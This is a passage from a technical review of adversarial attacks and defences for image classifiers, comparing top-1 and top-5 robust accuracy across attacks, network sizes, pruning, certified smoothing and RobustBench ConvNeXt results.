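Kurakin and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between networks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. They selected the images that the source network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and defined the transfer rate as the share of these that the target network also got wrong. For top-5 scoring, "wrong" means that the true label is outside the network's top five predictions. They also published the target's error rate on all the attacked images. The table shows both measures for attacks computed on one Inception v3 and tried on another that started from different random weights.

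| Attack | Transfer rate, top-1 | Transfer rate, top-5 | Error on all images, top-1 | Error on all images, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 50% | 52% | 28% |
| Basic iter. | 46% | 15% | 51% | 17% |
| Iter. l.l. | 13% | 8% | 32% | 12% |

Over all images, the error FGSM causes on the target network falls by almost half, from 52% by top-1 to 28% by top-5, and the error from basic iter. falls from 51% to 17%. The transfer rates suggest that FGSM is nearly as harmful by top-5 as by top-1 and that basic iter. loses most of its effect, partly because they count only images that the attack made the source network misclassify. FGSM caused errors on 65% of images on the source network by top-1 but only 46% by top-5, so its top-5 transfer rate covers a smaller set of images, those it had damaged most. Selection matters less for basic iter., which caused nearly the same error on the source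 by either score (78% and 76%).

The two attacks do differ, but the difference is visible only in top-5 accuracy. On all images, FGSM and basic iter. are one point apart by top-1 and eleven by top-5. A basic iter. perturbation is closely fitted to the network that produced it. On a different network, it often moves the true label out of first place but not much further down.

The same experiment includes Inception v4, a larger network of the same family. When the researchers attacked each network directly with FGSM, Inception v4 had a top-1 error of 62%, compared with 65% and 66% for the two Inception v3 networks, and a top-5 error of 40%, compared with 46% for both. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about four points, so only the top-5 difference is clearly outside it. Under basic iter., Inception v4's error was at least five points lower on both scores. Under iter. l.l., every network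 was wrong on at least 94% of the images by either score, and the small differences between networks are not meaningful.

### A larger architecture

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports both scores for more networks, using 10,000 test images and a budget of about 16. Tramèr and colleagues compared Inception v3 with the larger Inception-ResNet v2, both undefended and with the adversarial training of 2016. The table shows accuracies, converted from their error rates, under two attacks: step l.l. after a random first step, and two ordinary steps of iter. l.l. The accuracy ratio is in brackets.

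| Network | Random first step, top-1 | Random first step, top-5 | Two steps, top-1 | Two steps, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 20.0% (0.26) | 42.9% (0.46) | 13.7% (0.18) | 29.8% (0.32) |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 43.7% (0.54) | 70.7% (0.74) | 30.1% (0.37) | 54.6% (0.57) |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 35.2% (0.45) | 62.9% (0.67) | 41.7% (0.53) | 70.4% (0.75) |
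| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 62.5% (0.78) | 85.0% (0.89) | 58.4% (0.73) | 83.5% (0.88) |

The larger network is ahead in every pair by both scores, and the gaps of 13 points or more are far beyond sampling error. The two scores also rank these networks in the same order under each attack, although the order changes between attacks. By both scores, the undefended Inception-ResNet v2 beats the adversarially trained Inception v3 when the attack starts with a random step, but loses to it under the two-step attack.

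Top-1 and top-5 accuracy also rank the networks in the same order under transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues added three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses step l.l. images made from other, fixed networks as well as from the network being trained. For each of seven networks, they then took the lowest accuracy over attacks transferred from models that none of the seven had trained with. These accuracies run from 48.8% to 73.0% by top-1 and from 75.5% to 92.1% by top-5. The two rankings also match under direct attack with step l.l.

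The larger architecture does better on both top-1 and top-5 accuracy, at least under such short attacks. The two architectures differ in more than size, so the advantage may not come from size alone.

### ResNet-50 with most of its weights removed

A better test would use networks with real robustness to multi-step attacks and vary their size within one architecture. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) come close to this in *HYDRA*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, deleted 95% or 99% of its weights, and tested the pruned networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

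Sehwag and colleagues gave every weight an importance score and used only the weights with the largest scores in each forward pass. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the scores by gradient descent to minimize the loss on attacked images. Random starting scores worked badly, so they started the scores in proportion to the trained weights. They then deleted the low-scoring weights and trained the remaining ones further against attacks. For comparison, they also pruned the same network by deleting the weights closest to zero.

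| Network | Clean, top-1 | Robust, top-1 | Ratio | Clean, top-5 | Robust, top-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 60.2% | 32.0% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 61.1% | 0.74 |
| 5% left, learned scores | 47.1% | 21.4% | 0.45 | 72.2% | 46.6% | 0.65 |
| 5% left, weight size | 45.0% | 19.6% | 0.44 | 70.2% | 43.3% | 0.62 |
| 1% left, learned scores | 31.5% | 13.0% | 0.41 | 56.2% | 31.2% | 0.56 |
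| 1% left, weight size | 24.8% | 9.8% | 0.40 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 0.51 |

The five networks rank in the same order on all four measures of robustness (accuracy and ratio, each by top-1 and top-5). Larger networks are more robust, and at both sparsity levels, pruning by learned scores gives a more robust network than pruning by weight size.

The networks differ in the number of connections, though, not filters or layers, so this experiment does not repeat the 2016 width experiment with a better attack. The small networks also inherited their weights from the large one. On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues also trained a compact network from scratch. A VGG-16 with 1% of its weights had 24.6% robust accuracy when trained from scratch and 41.7% when pruned. Small ImageNet networks trained from scratch might therefore fall further behind than those in the table. Sehwag and colleagues gave no top-5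 results for the CIFAR-10 comparison.

### How large the lead is

Removing 99% of the weights lowers robust accuracy by 19.0 points in top-1 and 29.9 in top-5, so size seems to matter more when measured by top-5. The adversarially trained Inception networks suggest the opposite, because two extra blocks raised accuracy at ε = 4 by 1.7 points in top-1 and 0.8 in top-5. The limits at 0% and 100% help reconcile these results. When top-1 accuracy is low, the networks' top-1 scores are all close to 0%, and their top-5 scores are further apart. When top-5 accuracy is above 90%, the top-5 scores are all close to 100%.

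Odds are less sensitive to this crowding. The odds are the number of images classified correctly for each one classified incorrectly, or p/(1 − p) for an accuracy of p, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the larger network's odds divided by the smaller network's, and it is 1 when the two are equally robust. The table gives the odds ratios for the comparisons above, using learned scores for the pruned networks.

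| Larger network against smaller | Lead, top-1 | Lead, top-5 | Odds ratio, top-1 | Odds ratio, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra blocks, undefended, step l.l. at ε = 4 | 2.8 points | 3.3 points | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Two extra blocks, adversarially trained, same attack | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 and Inception v3, undefended, random first step | 23.7 | 27.8 | 3.10 | 3.21 |
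| The same pair, adversarially trained | 27.3 | 22.1 | 3.07 | 3.34 |
| ResNet-50, all weights and 5%, PGD | 10.6 | 14.5 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| ResNet-50, all weights and 1%, PGD | 19.0 | 29.9 | 3.15 | 3.46 |

In percentage points, the top-5 lead is between half and one and a half times the top-1 lead. The odds ratios for top-1 and top-5 are within about 10% of each other in every row, so most of the apparent difference in the size of the lead comes from where the accuracies fall between 0% and 100%.

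There are exceptions. The adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 has an odds ratio over Inception v3 of 1.33 by top-1 and 1.61 by top-5 under step l.l. without the random first step, though masked gradients make that attack a poor measure. The effect of a defence can also differ between the two scores. Under iter. l.l. at ε = 16, the 2016 adversarial training doubled the odds by top-1, from a very low base, but raised them only about a quarter by top-5.

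The ceiling also makes label leaking look weaker by top-5 accuracy in the 2016 network trained on FGSM images. At ε = 8, its ratio was 1.16 by top-1 and 1.04 by top-5, but the top-5 ratio could not have exceeded 1.07 because clean top-5 accuracy was already 93.2%. The attack cut top-1 errors by 52% and top-5 errors by 54%.

### Reversals in later papers

The clearest later disagreement between top-1 and top-5 accuracy is in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposes a defence that trains a network to give a clean image and its attacked version similar scores. The paper compares this defence with earlier ones on Inception v3. The 2016 adversarial training has higher top-1 accuracy than ensemble adversarial training (1.5% against 1.3%) but lower top-5 accuracy (5.5% against 6.5%).

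The figures for the 2016 method and the undefended network (0.7% and 4.4%) match those Kurakin and colleagues had published for iter. l.l. at ε = 16, and were probably copied from that paper. If so, the ensemble figures come from a different and larger set of attacks, which could explain the reversal. In any case, a network with 1.5% accuracy is no more useful than one with 1.3%.

The same paper tested its defence on the larger ResNet-101. Under direct attack, ResNet-101 had higher top-1 accuracy than Inception v3 (30.2% against 27.9%), but the difference in top-5 accuracy (55.8% against 55.4%) was within sampling error. Under transferred attacks, Inception v3 led by more than ten points on both scores. This pattern may be a sign of masked gradients, and later work makes that more likely. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) attacked a residual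 network trained with this defence and found that its claimed robustness did not hold. The earlier paper's top-1 and top-5 figures are therefore not good evidence of how model size affects robustness.

Undefended networks often fall to zero top-1 accuracy under attack, so only their top-5 scores can be compared. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked five ImageNet networks with an optimizer that lowered the probability of the true label. The root-mean-square change to a pixel value was between 1.2 and 1.6. All five networks had 0% top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy was 25% for ResNet-50, 22% for ResNet-101, 24% for ResNet-152, 18% for GoogLeNet and 15% for VGG-16.

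Under a one-step attack with much larger changes to the images, the deeper ResNets appear more robust, but only by top-5 accuracy. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 scored 5%, 4% and 4% by top-1 and 18%, 20% and 23% by top-5. If this held up, it would be a case where size helps by one measure and not the other. However, Liu and colleagues used 100 images, so top-5 differences of up to about 11 points could be due to chance.

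*Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023) also reports both top-1 and top-5 error for undefended versions of AlexNet, ResNet-101 and a small network called RegNetY 400MF. It concludes that ResNet-101 is the most resilient under FGSM, whereas Su and colleagues found AlexNet the most robust of their networks under multi-step attacks. The disagreement probably depends more on the choice of attack than on the choice of score.

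### Mixed scores

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is meaningful only if both use the same score, and published tables do not always show which score they use. In an ImageNet test of networks at two widths, Wu and colleagues label the clean accuracy as top-5 and leave the robust accuracy unlabelled. Mixing the scores can change the ratio substantially. For the unpruned ResNet-50, dividing top-1 robust accuracy by top-5 clean accuracy gives 32.0/82.4 = 0.39, whereas the correct ratio is 0.53 for top-1 and 0.74 for top-5.

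## Attacks designed to push the true label out of the top five

Most published top-5 accuracies on attacked ImageNet images come from attacks that aim only to change a network's top prediction. Such an attack may stop once the true label drops to second place, so top-5 accuracy under it is an upper bound on top-5 robust accuracy. The true top-1 robust accuracy is a lower bound, because if no permitted change can move the true label out of first place, none can move it out of the top five.

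A top-5 attack has a stricter goal. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, define it for any number of guesses K through a margin:

margin = P_K − P_true

P_true is the probability that the network gives the true label, and P_K is the probability of the Kth most likely wrong class. The attack succeeds when P_K exceeds P_true, because K wrong classes then outrank the true one. This is the usual definition of an adversarial example when K = 1, while K = 5 requires a single change to the image to put five wrong classes above the true label.

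### Where ordinary attacks leave the label

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran several ordinary attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and recorded where the true label ranked afterwards. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly.

| Attack | Success by top-1 | True label still in top five | Average rank of true label |
|---|---|---|---|
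| Carlini-Wagner, long search | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, short search | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD, ten steps | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| PGD with momentum, ten steps | 99.9% | 1.9% | 404.4 |

Four of the five attacks are almost equally strong by top-1 accuracy, but the top-5 accuracy they leave ranges from 1.9% to 87.0%. The Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to find small changes, and its long search finds smaller ones than its short search. The average ℓ2 length was 0.52 for the long search, 1.27 for the short search and about 14 for PGD. The long search changes the image only just enough for a wrong class chosen in advance to rank first, which usually leaves the true label close behind. PGD uses its whole budget of 16/255 and keeps lowering the true label's probability after the top prediction has changed.

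DeepFool, a 2016 attack, also looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the top prediction. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) tested it on four undefended networks with 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The attack never pushed the original label below third place, and in almost every case it only swapped the first and second labels. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, has the same aim, so its images are probably a poor test of top-5 robustness too.

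### kFool, step by step

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, extended DeepFool into a top-k attack called kFool. Both methods treat the boundary between the true class and each wrong class as flat near the image. Let F_true be the network's score for the true class and Fᵢ its score for wrong class i. The difference

fᵢ(x) = F_true(x) − Fᵢ(x)

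is positive while the true class is ahead and zero on the boundary. If wᵢ is the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the pixels, the distance to the flattened boundary is dᵢ = fᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖. DeepFool moves the image straight towards the nearest boundary and repeats this until the first guess changes. That move can take the image further from the other boundaries.

kFool approaches k boundaries at once:

1. It takes the k wrong classes with the highest scores, which stand in for the k nearest boundaries. For each one, it computes the distance dᵢ and the unit normal uᵢ = wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary.
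2. It adds up the unit normals. The sum Σuᵢ is the gradient of the total distance Σdᵢ, so moving in the opposite direction shortens the total distance fastest.
3. It moves the image by r = −( Σdᵢ / ‖Σuᵢ‖² ) · Σuᵢ. If the boundaries really were flat, this step would bring the total distance to exactly zero.
4. It recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point and repeats the procedure until the true label is outside the top k.

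Suppose k is 2 and the two boundaries are at right angles, 1 and 3 units from the image. The total distance is 4 and ‖Σuᵢ‖² is 2, so the image moves 2 units towards each boundary. It ends up 1 unit past the first and 1 unit short of the second. If the boundaries were exactly flat, the attack would stall there, because the signed distances, −1 and 1, sum to zero. Real boundaries curve, so the distances at the new point usually differ from these values and the next step can make progress.

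The example also shows why kFool does not find the smallest change. The shortest way past both boundaries is 1 unit towards the first and 3 towards the second, but kFool weights every boundary equally, regardless of distance. With two boundaries, it moves towards both unless they face in exactly opposite directions, but with five it can move away from a boundary whose normal points against the other four.

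For an ℓ∞ budget, kFool uses only the signs of Σuᵢ, so every pixel value changes by the same amount. Tursynbek and colleagues used this version for their main comparison. The table shows how often each attack pushed the true label out of the top one or the top five for an undefended ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The researchers set the strength of FGSM so that it changed the first guess on about 90% of images.

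| Attack | Out of the top one | Out of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 89.2% | 43.7% |
| kFool, k = 3 | 100% | 5.0% |
| kFool, k = 5 | 100% | 99.6% |

Under DeepFool, this network has a top-1 accuracy of 0% and a top-5 accuracy of 100%. Nearly all of that top-5 accuracy disappears under kFool when the attack is designed to push the true label out of the top five. An attack designed for the top three still leaves the label in the top five on 95% of images, so the attack has to use the same k as the accuracy being measured.

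However, CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which makes its top-5 figures hard to compare with those for ImageNet. To leave the top five, the true label has to fall behind five of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only five of 999 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network that ranked the classes at random would leave the true label outside the top five half the time, which is close to the result for FGSM. That attack changed the images by an average of 35% of their ℓ2 length, so it may have damaged them enough to make the network's ranking nearly random.

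On an undefended ResNet-18 tested on ImageNet, pushing the true label out of the top five took about 2.5 times as large a change to the image as pushing it out of first place. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbation, divided by the length of the image, was 0.0061 for kFool with k = 5 and 0.0024 for DeepFool, which targets only the top prediction. The kFool perturbation was still smaller than the 0.0095 that FGSM used to change the top prediction on 90% of images.

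The factor of 2.5 compares two fast, approximate methods, and slower ones can succeed with smaller changes. In a separate speed test on ImageNet, kFool took 0.68 seconds per image and made an average relative change of 0.0043. A top-5 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack took 33.3 seconds per image, but its average change was about half as large, at 0.0022. Both pushed the label out of the top five on more than 99% of images. A network that resists kFool at a given perturbation budget may therefore still be vulnerable to a slower top-5 attack at the same budget.

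### The rank of the true label after an attack

The rank of the true label after an attack shows whether the label has left the top k for any k, whereas a success rate requires choosing k in advance. A label ranked 20th, for example, is outside the top one, the top five and the top ten. *FDA*, a 2019 paper on attacking a network's internal features, averaged the new rank of the original prediction over the misclassified images. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) averages the rank of the true class over all the test images and calls this measure the interest class rank. On ImageNet, it runs from 1, when the true label is still first, to 1,000, when it is last.

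They also proposed a loss that lowers the true label's rank without choosing any k. It is the cross-entropy for the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all the classes. Each cross-entropy is log Σe^z minus the score of one class, where the z are the scores of all the classes. The logarithm is the same in every term and cancels, which leaves

normalised loss = average score of all classes − score of the true class

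Raising this loss lowers the true class's score relative to all the other classes together. Zhang and colleagues give an example of three classes with scores of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first is the true class. The table shows the direction in which each loss would change the scores if the attacker could adjust them directly.

| Loss | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
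| Carlini-Wagner | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Normalised | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss raises the score of only the strongest wrong class, and cross-entropy raises that class's score about four times as much as the third class's. Both work well for changing the first guess quickly. The normalised loss raises every wrong class equally, so it may take longer to change the first guess, but it pushes the true label further down the ranking. It also lacks the exponential factor that caused the zero-loss problem in wide undefended networks.

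Zhang and colleagues tested the three losses on 1,000 images, with perturbations of at most 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255. They computed the perturbations on an undefended ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. The table gives the average rank of the true label, with the top-1 success rate in brackets.

| Loss | ResNet-50, direct attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
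| Carlini-Wagner | 390 (100%) | 14.8 (76.5%) | 24.2 (85.6%) | 5.5 (34.6%) |
| Cross-entropy | 753 (100%) | 34.2 (75.4%) | 61.2 (85.2%) | 7.5 (34.8%) |
| Normalised | 1,000 (100%) | 72.1 (75.8%) | 144.8 (85.6%) | 13.4 (36.8%) |

With the normalised loss, the direct attack pushed the true label to last place among the 1,000 classes on every image. On the other networks, its average rank was about twice that under cross-entropy, but the top-1 success rate hardly changed. Top-1 accuracy alone would therefore not show most of the difference between these attacks.

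These results go against a common belief, which comes partly from Kurakin and colleagues, that stronger white-box attacks transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues found that multi-step attacks had transferred poorly because they took too few or too small steps and so perturbed images less than FGSM did. With enough steps, they transferred better than FGSM. With 20 steps of size 1/255, which the 2016 "basic iter." attack used at its largest budget, the true label's average rank on other networks was only about 15. Small steps may therefore help explain why that attack moved the true label out of first place on other networks but rarely out of the top five.

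The normalised loss and cross-entropy had the same budget and step size, so perturbation size cannot be the main reason that the normalised loss does better. A plausible reason is that a second network undoes part of the damage. A small recovery returns a label ranked second on the first network to first place, but a label ranked last can recover a long way and still be outside the top five. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added random noise to the attacked images. The true label's average rank on ResNet-50 improved from 1,000 to 201 for the normalised loss and from 753 to 71 for cross-entropy.

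The true label's average rank does not give top-5 accuracy, because a few true labels that rank very low can skew the average. In Zhang and Wu's test, the short Carlini-Wagner search produced an average rank of 20.4, but half of the true labels were still in the top five. Comparing top-5 robustness requires the share of true labels ranked below fifth place.

### Ordered top-k attacks

Zhang and Wu introduced the ordered top-k attack, which also sets the wrong classes that fill the first k places and their order. They define a target probability distribution with those classes on top in the chosen order, then search for a small change to the image that brings the network's output close to that distribution.

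*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) expresses the required order as a set of inequalities between scores. Because the network's last layer is linear, quadratic programming, a standard optimization method, can find the smallest change to that layer's inputs that satisfies every inequality. The attack then changes the pixels to move the layer's inputs towards that solution, and repeats the process. With 60 steps on an undefended ResNet-50, it put ten randomly chosen classes in the right order on 99.8% of images, compared with 10.0% for the earlier method. With 20 classes, it succeeded on 25.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 91.8% for DenseNet-121.

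These attacks show how much control an attacker can have over an undefended network, but they have to do more than push the true label out of the top five. An ordered attack that does so still counts as a failure if two of its five target classes are in the wrong order. Its success rate can therefore make a network's top-5 predictions look more robust than they are.

### A defence with 90% top-5 accuracy

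An attack can aim to push the true label out of the top five and still be too weak to test a defence properly, as happened with a defence called post-averaging. In *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019) replaced a network's output for an image with the average of its outputs at 361 points, the image itself and others near it. They applied this to a VGG16 network without retraining it. In one set of tests, an attack succeeded only if the true label left the top five, a criterion called "top-5-miss". The table gives accuracies on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

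| Attack | Undefended, top-5 | Defended, top-5 | Defended, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 91.1% | 71.9% |
| FGSM | 15.4% | 88.9% | 34.4% |
| PGD | 1.0% | 90.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepFool | 5.3% | 90.3% | 50.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30.0% | 90.5% | 32.1% |

The defended network faced only transferred attacks, because Lin and colleagues computed all the attacked images on the undefended network. Its top-5 figures look excellent under these attacks, but an attacker who knew about the averaging would attack the averaged output instead.

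The last column already suggests that the defence is fragile. The defended network's top-1 accuracy on the attacked images was 70.5% when PGD stopped at the top-1 criterion, but only 31.7% when PGD had to push the true label out of the top five. The budget was the same in both cases, and the attacks still came from the undefended network. As in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks that pushed the label further down one network's ranking reduced another network's accuracy more.

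*Square Attack* (2019) tested post-averaging with the random search that AutoAttack also uses. On an ImageNet network with 77.3% clean accuracy, top-1 robust accuracy at the same budget was 76.1% under PGD but only 0.4% under Square Attack. This is a top-1 result on a different network from the VGG16 in the table, but it makes the 90% figure hard to believe without a top-5 attack on the defended network itself. Reza and colleagues have since adapted Square Attack to the top-K goal, so a suitable attack exists.

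### Adversarial training and the top five

Adversarial training normally uses attacks on the first guess, but it also gives the top five some protection. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool with k = 5 on ImageNet networks that had trained against PGD at various budgets. On average, pushing the label out of the top five took a larger change to the image for these networks than for networks without adversarial training.

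This may be because PGD itself often pushes the true label out of the top five. It did so on 93% of images with Zhang and Wu's undefended ResNet-50, so a network trained against PGD has to resist large falls in rank as well as small ones. Training against an attack that stops at the nearest decision boundary might protect top-5 accuracy less.

The test measures the average size of kFool's changes, so it doesn't give top-5 robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Those changes are also larger than necessary, possibly by different factors for defended and undefended networks. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

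### A guarantee for the top five

An attack can show that a network is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proves that no change below a certain ℓ2 length can push a label out of the top k.

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a smoothed one. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and counts how often the original classifier chooses each label. The k most frequent labels are the smoothed classifier's top-k prediction. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so these frequencies cannot change abruptly.

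Let p be the probability of the true label under noise, and let q be the total probability of some group of wrong labels. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a change of ℓ2 length R,

the true label keeps at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ )

the group has at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ )

For k = 1, the label is safe until its strongest rival can catch up, which gives a certified radius of

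R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

where q is the probability of that one rival. For larger k, all of the k strongest rivals have to overtake the true label. Jia and colleagues consider the t weakest of those k, for every t from 1 to k. If the group's highest possible total, divided by t, is below the true label's lowest possible probability, at least one member of the group must still be behind the true label. The true label is then still in the top k. The certified radius is the largest R that some choice of t can guarantee.

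Suppose, for example, that σ is 0.5, the true label has a probability of 40%, and its five strongest rivals have 30%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 4%. The radius for k = 1 is 0.25 × (−0.253 + 0.524), or about 0.07. For k = 5, using the three weakest rivals, which total 14%, gives the largest radius. At R = 0.42, the true label could fall to 13.6% and the three rivals could rise to a total of 40.7%, an average of 13.6% each. Below that radius, they cannot all overtake the true label. The top-five guarantee therefore extends about six times as far as the top-one guarantee, because a single strong rival no longer determines the result.

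Jia and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no larger radius is possible without further assumptions about the original classifier. They estimate the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance of error per image.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose true label is guaranteed to stay in the top k under any perturbation within a given radius. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, it was 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5. As the radius grew, the gaps between the three accuracies stayed about as large on ImageNet as they were on clean images, but they shrank on CIFAR-10.

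Unlike top-5 accuracy under PGD, the 62.8% cannot fall if someone designs a better attack within that radius. But the radius is small for ImageNet, about a twelfth of the ℓ2 length that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the original network many times per image.

### Model size under top-5 attacks

No published study appears to train one design at several sizes and test each with a top-5 attack. Jia and colleagues certified one network per dataset, and the kFool tests on undefended networks also used one per dataset. Other papers compare several networks from different families.

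Mopuri and colleagues measured how far ordinary attacks with a budget of 10 pushed the original label down the rankings of four undefended networks. Their score is higher when the label falls further. Under FGSM, it was 0.70 for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and 0.19 for ResNet-152. Parameter count cannot explain this difference, because both networks have about 60 million parameters. Under PGD, a stronger attack, the scores were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.71.

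Tursynbek and colleagues used kFool to build universal perturbations, single patterns that work on most images, for three undefended ImageNet networks. With a budget of 10, the pattern for each network pushed the label out of the top three on 67.2% of images for ResNet-18, 73.2% for VGG-16 and 85.5% for MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2, the smallest network, did worst, but VGG-16 did worse than ResNet-18 despite having more than ten times as many parameters.

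The closest to a controlled comparison comes from the transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues, which included ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, two networks that share a design but differ in depth. On CIFAR-100, perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 with the normalised loss gave the true label an average rank of 48.3 in the shallower network and 52.4 in the deeper one. With cross-entropy, the ranks were 24.3 and 25.2. On CIFAR-10, with the normalised loss, they were 8.2 and 8.0. Depth made almost no difference, but both networks were undefended and the attacks were not computed on them. The deeper network may also resemble the source network more closely, which would make transferred attacks more effective against it.

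For adversarially trained networks, the limits on top-5 robust accuracy can sometimes show which network is more robust without a top-5 attack. Sehwag and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 before and after removing most of its weights. If their top-1 figures under PGD are accurate, top-5 robust accuracy must be between 32.0% and 61.1% for the full network and between 13.0% and 31.2% for the one with 1% of its weights. These ranges do not overlap, so no top-5 attack could reverse the order of the two networks. The range for the network with 5% of its weights overlaps both, so ranking it would require a top-5 attack on all three.

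## What the ImageNet robustness leaderboard shows about size

RobustBench ranks about 30 robust ImageNet networks, from ResNet-18 to designs with almost 200 million parameters. Several research groups have entered the same design in two or more sizes, so these versions can be compared, although the organisers did not set up the leaderboard to test the effect of size.

### What an entry reports

Each RobustBench entry gives a network's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack. Both are top-1 figures, as *VanillaBench* notes. On ImageNet, the attack has the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The leaderboard ranks networks by a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if someone has found a stronger attack on that network.

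*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) restricts which defences can enter its leaderboard. A network must have gradients with respect to the image that are generally non-zero, produce its output without randomness, and classify images without running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust, so the rules lower the risk that a high score is due to gradient masking.

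The entry also lists the architecture and whether the network trained on extra images. It omits the number of parameters, the length of training and the resolution of the test images, all of which matter when comparing sizes.

### Four sizes of ConvNeXt

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists the parameter counts of 21 robust networks and their accuracy on the same 1,000 validation images. Nineteen are from RobustBench and two are from ARES, another collection of robust models.

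The longest series within one family is the four ConvNeXts in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). They replaced ConvNeXt's first layer, which cuts the image into 4-by-4-pixel patches, with a convolutional stem, a short stack of small convolutions. The table gives results on the 1,000 images and on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, 1,000 images | Robust | Ratio | Clean, 5,000 images | Robust | Ratio |
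|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 73.4% | 50.1% | 0.68 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 million | 75.0% | 53.6% | 0.71 | 74.1% | 52.4% | 0.71 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 77.1% | 58.5% | 0.76 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 0.74 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198.1 million | 78.1% | 60.5% | 0.77 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 0.75 |

Robust accuracy and the accuracy ratio both rise with each increase in network size on both sets of images. From the smallest network to the largest, clean accuracy rises by four to five points and robust accuracy by eight to ten, so the larger networks' higher clean accuracy does not fully explain their higher robust accuracy. On the 5,000 images, robust accuracy rises by about three points each time the number of parameters doubles. The CIFAR-10 scaling law predicts a rise of 0.9 points for a doubling from 100 million parameters, though for a different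 design and budget.

The measured benefit of size depends on the attack here too. Under 100-step PGD, the four networks score 55.1%, 56.1%, 61.0% and 61.6% on the 1,000 images. The largest leads the smallest by 6.5 points instead of 10.4, and the gain from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.0. PGD overestimates the smallest network's accuracy by 5.0 points and the largest's by only 1.1. In undefended CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary PGD overestimated the wide networks' accuracy more, because it failed more often on them.

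### How much the sample matters

For two networks with accuracies near 55%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points with 1,000 images and 2.0 points with 5,000. In the 1,000-image results, only the step from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B exceeds the margin. In the 5,000-image results, the first two steps exceed it (3.0 and 3.7 points), but the last, from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, does not (1.6 points).

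As in the 2016 comparisons, these margins are somewhat too wide because both networks classify the same images. The proper margin depends on d, the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right under attack, and is about

1.96 · √( d / n )

If d were 15%, the margin on 5,000 images would be 1.1 points, and the last step would also exceed it. The published tables do not include d.

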